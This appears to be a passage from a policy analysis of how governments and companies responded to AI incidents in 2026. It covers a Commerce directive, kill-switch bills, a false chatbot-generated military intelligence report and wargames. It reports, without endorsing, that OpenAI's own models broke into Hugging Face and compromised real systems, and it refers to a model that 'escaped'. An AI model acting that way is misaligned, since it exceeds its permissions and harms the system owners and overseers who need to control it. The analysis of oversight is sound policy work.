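The table sorts the year's decisions by how much they bind anyone.

| Decision | What came just before | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive on two Anthropic models, June | Officials judged the safeguards too weak | Anthropic took the models offline |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Break-ins by its own models, and test results | Nobody; OpenAI chose to stop and to restart |
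| Kill-switch bill, July | The Hugging Face disclosure | Nobody, unless it passes |
| Sanders's bill, September | More disclosures by AI companies | Nobody, unless it passes |
| Burnham's speech, November | A letter from MPs and peers, and months of incidents | Nobody; Britain will seek an agreement |

The only binding limit was based on a judgment about safeguards and came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Real incidents produced faster and more numerous responses than any exercise described so far, but those responses were voluntary measures or proposals. This is partly because Congress needs months or years to pass a law, whereas a government can issue a directive in days.

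### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

A near miss in the spring of 2026 had far higher stakes than the break-ins and drew a weaker response. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was false. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made the error look official.

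Armed personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship, and aircraft were in the air, when someone found the mistake. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) credits officials who looked more closely at the report, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst. The difference matters because the discovery is some reason for confidence only if it came from a routine check working as intended, not a lucky second look. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", wording that Tinsley and colleagues would expect to encourage precautions.

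The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions about the incident. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that almost nobody cared, because the technology world preferred to discuss imaginary disasters. That is a little unfair to Congress, because three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded within days of CNN's report. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the incident. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). But requesting an investigation is far less than changing how analysts may use chatbots, and none of the three senators controls the Pentagon.

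Biddle is right that the reaction was lopsided, but he dismisses the other danger too easily. Talk of AI ending humanity is often vague, as he says, but the models that broke into Hugging Face compromised real systems. Both dangers come from the home side's AI, and a leader who is serious about the risk from their own program has to consider both.

The ship incident also shows how fear of a rival can create a risk that a leader then overlooks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in case it has to fight China or another adversary that is ahead. This haste helps explain how an unchecked chatbot answer could nearly cause a fight with China. In the formula, racing increases the risk from the home program (*a*), and here it also made the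 rival more dangerous.

### An accident at home as a case against China

Leaders can also take an accident involving their own country's AI as a reason to fear another country's. CSIS did so in its account of the July exercise. It presents the Hugging Face break-in and Xi Jinping's speech a day later about leading a new global AI order as signs of the same coming age. It then recommends that Congress renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats and extend grants that help states defend their networks. It also recommends that American intelligence agencies keep lists of warning signs to track how adversaries adopt AI. It does not recommend a similar list for American laboratories, where the incident happened.

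These recommendations are sensible for a game about a Chinese attack, and stronger defences would also help against a runaway American model. But they would not raise readers' estimates of the risk from their own side's AI program. OpenAI similarly cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason both for stricter security rules and for quickly giving cyber defenders advanced AI, during what it calls a "defender's window". The company might be right about the window, but it sells the AI it wants defenders to have.

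This shift was harder after the break-ins because OpenAI identified its own models as the culprits in 2026, whereas the players of Robot Insurgency had to guess who had attacked them. If the company had stayed silent, an Australian official investigating strange activity on a health portal in June might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Prompt disclosure therefore helps correct leaders' judgments in a way that a wargame can't, because leaders learn whose AI caused the damage.

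### Plans that wait for a crisis

RAND designed its games with this order of events in mind. Smith and colleagues think the effects of artificial general intelligence are too large and uncertain for the American government to handle mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to evolve through crises and specific incidents that require a response. On this view, an exercise only needs to leave the government with a plan it can use when something goes wrong, even if officials come away no more worried.

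The events of 2026 fit the first half of this argument fairly well. After a break-in, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and a kill-switch bill appeared. The Commerce directive is an exception, since officials acted on a weakness before anyone had used it to cause a catastrophe. Waiting for crises is a poor strategy if the first serious one might be impossible to recover from, which is what people who worry about loss of control fear most.

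Exercise Cygnus offers some support for the second half, since ministers used the draft emergency bill that followed it when a different pandemic arrived. Similarly, OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking ability gave staff an agreed reason to tighten controls when the evidence on Astra came in. In both cases a document had to be ready, but leaders didn't have to be worried beforehand.

Plans can also prepare an organisation for the wrong thing. Curi's October report on the "day after" scenarios of AI companies describes rehearsals for a public revolt. A company that has practised calming an angry public may do that well after an accident but be no better at finding out why its model escaped. Likewise, a government whose plans cover only Chinese attacks would be prepared for another incident like Red Kraken but not for another like Hugging Face.

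Whether exercises work by preparing plans is easier to check than whether they change minds. After a game, the players could write down the order they would want to sign, the evidence that should trigger it and the official responsible. When an incident of the kind they had played next occurred, an auditor could check whether anyone had used the order and how many days that took, then compare the response with that of a department that had never played. OpenAI disclosed 19 cases in a few months, so the auditor would not have had to wait long.
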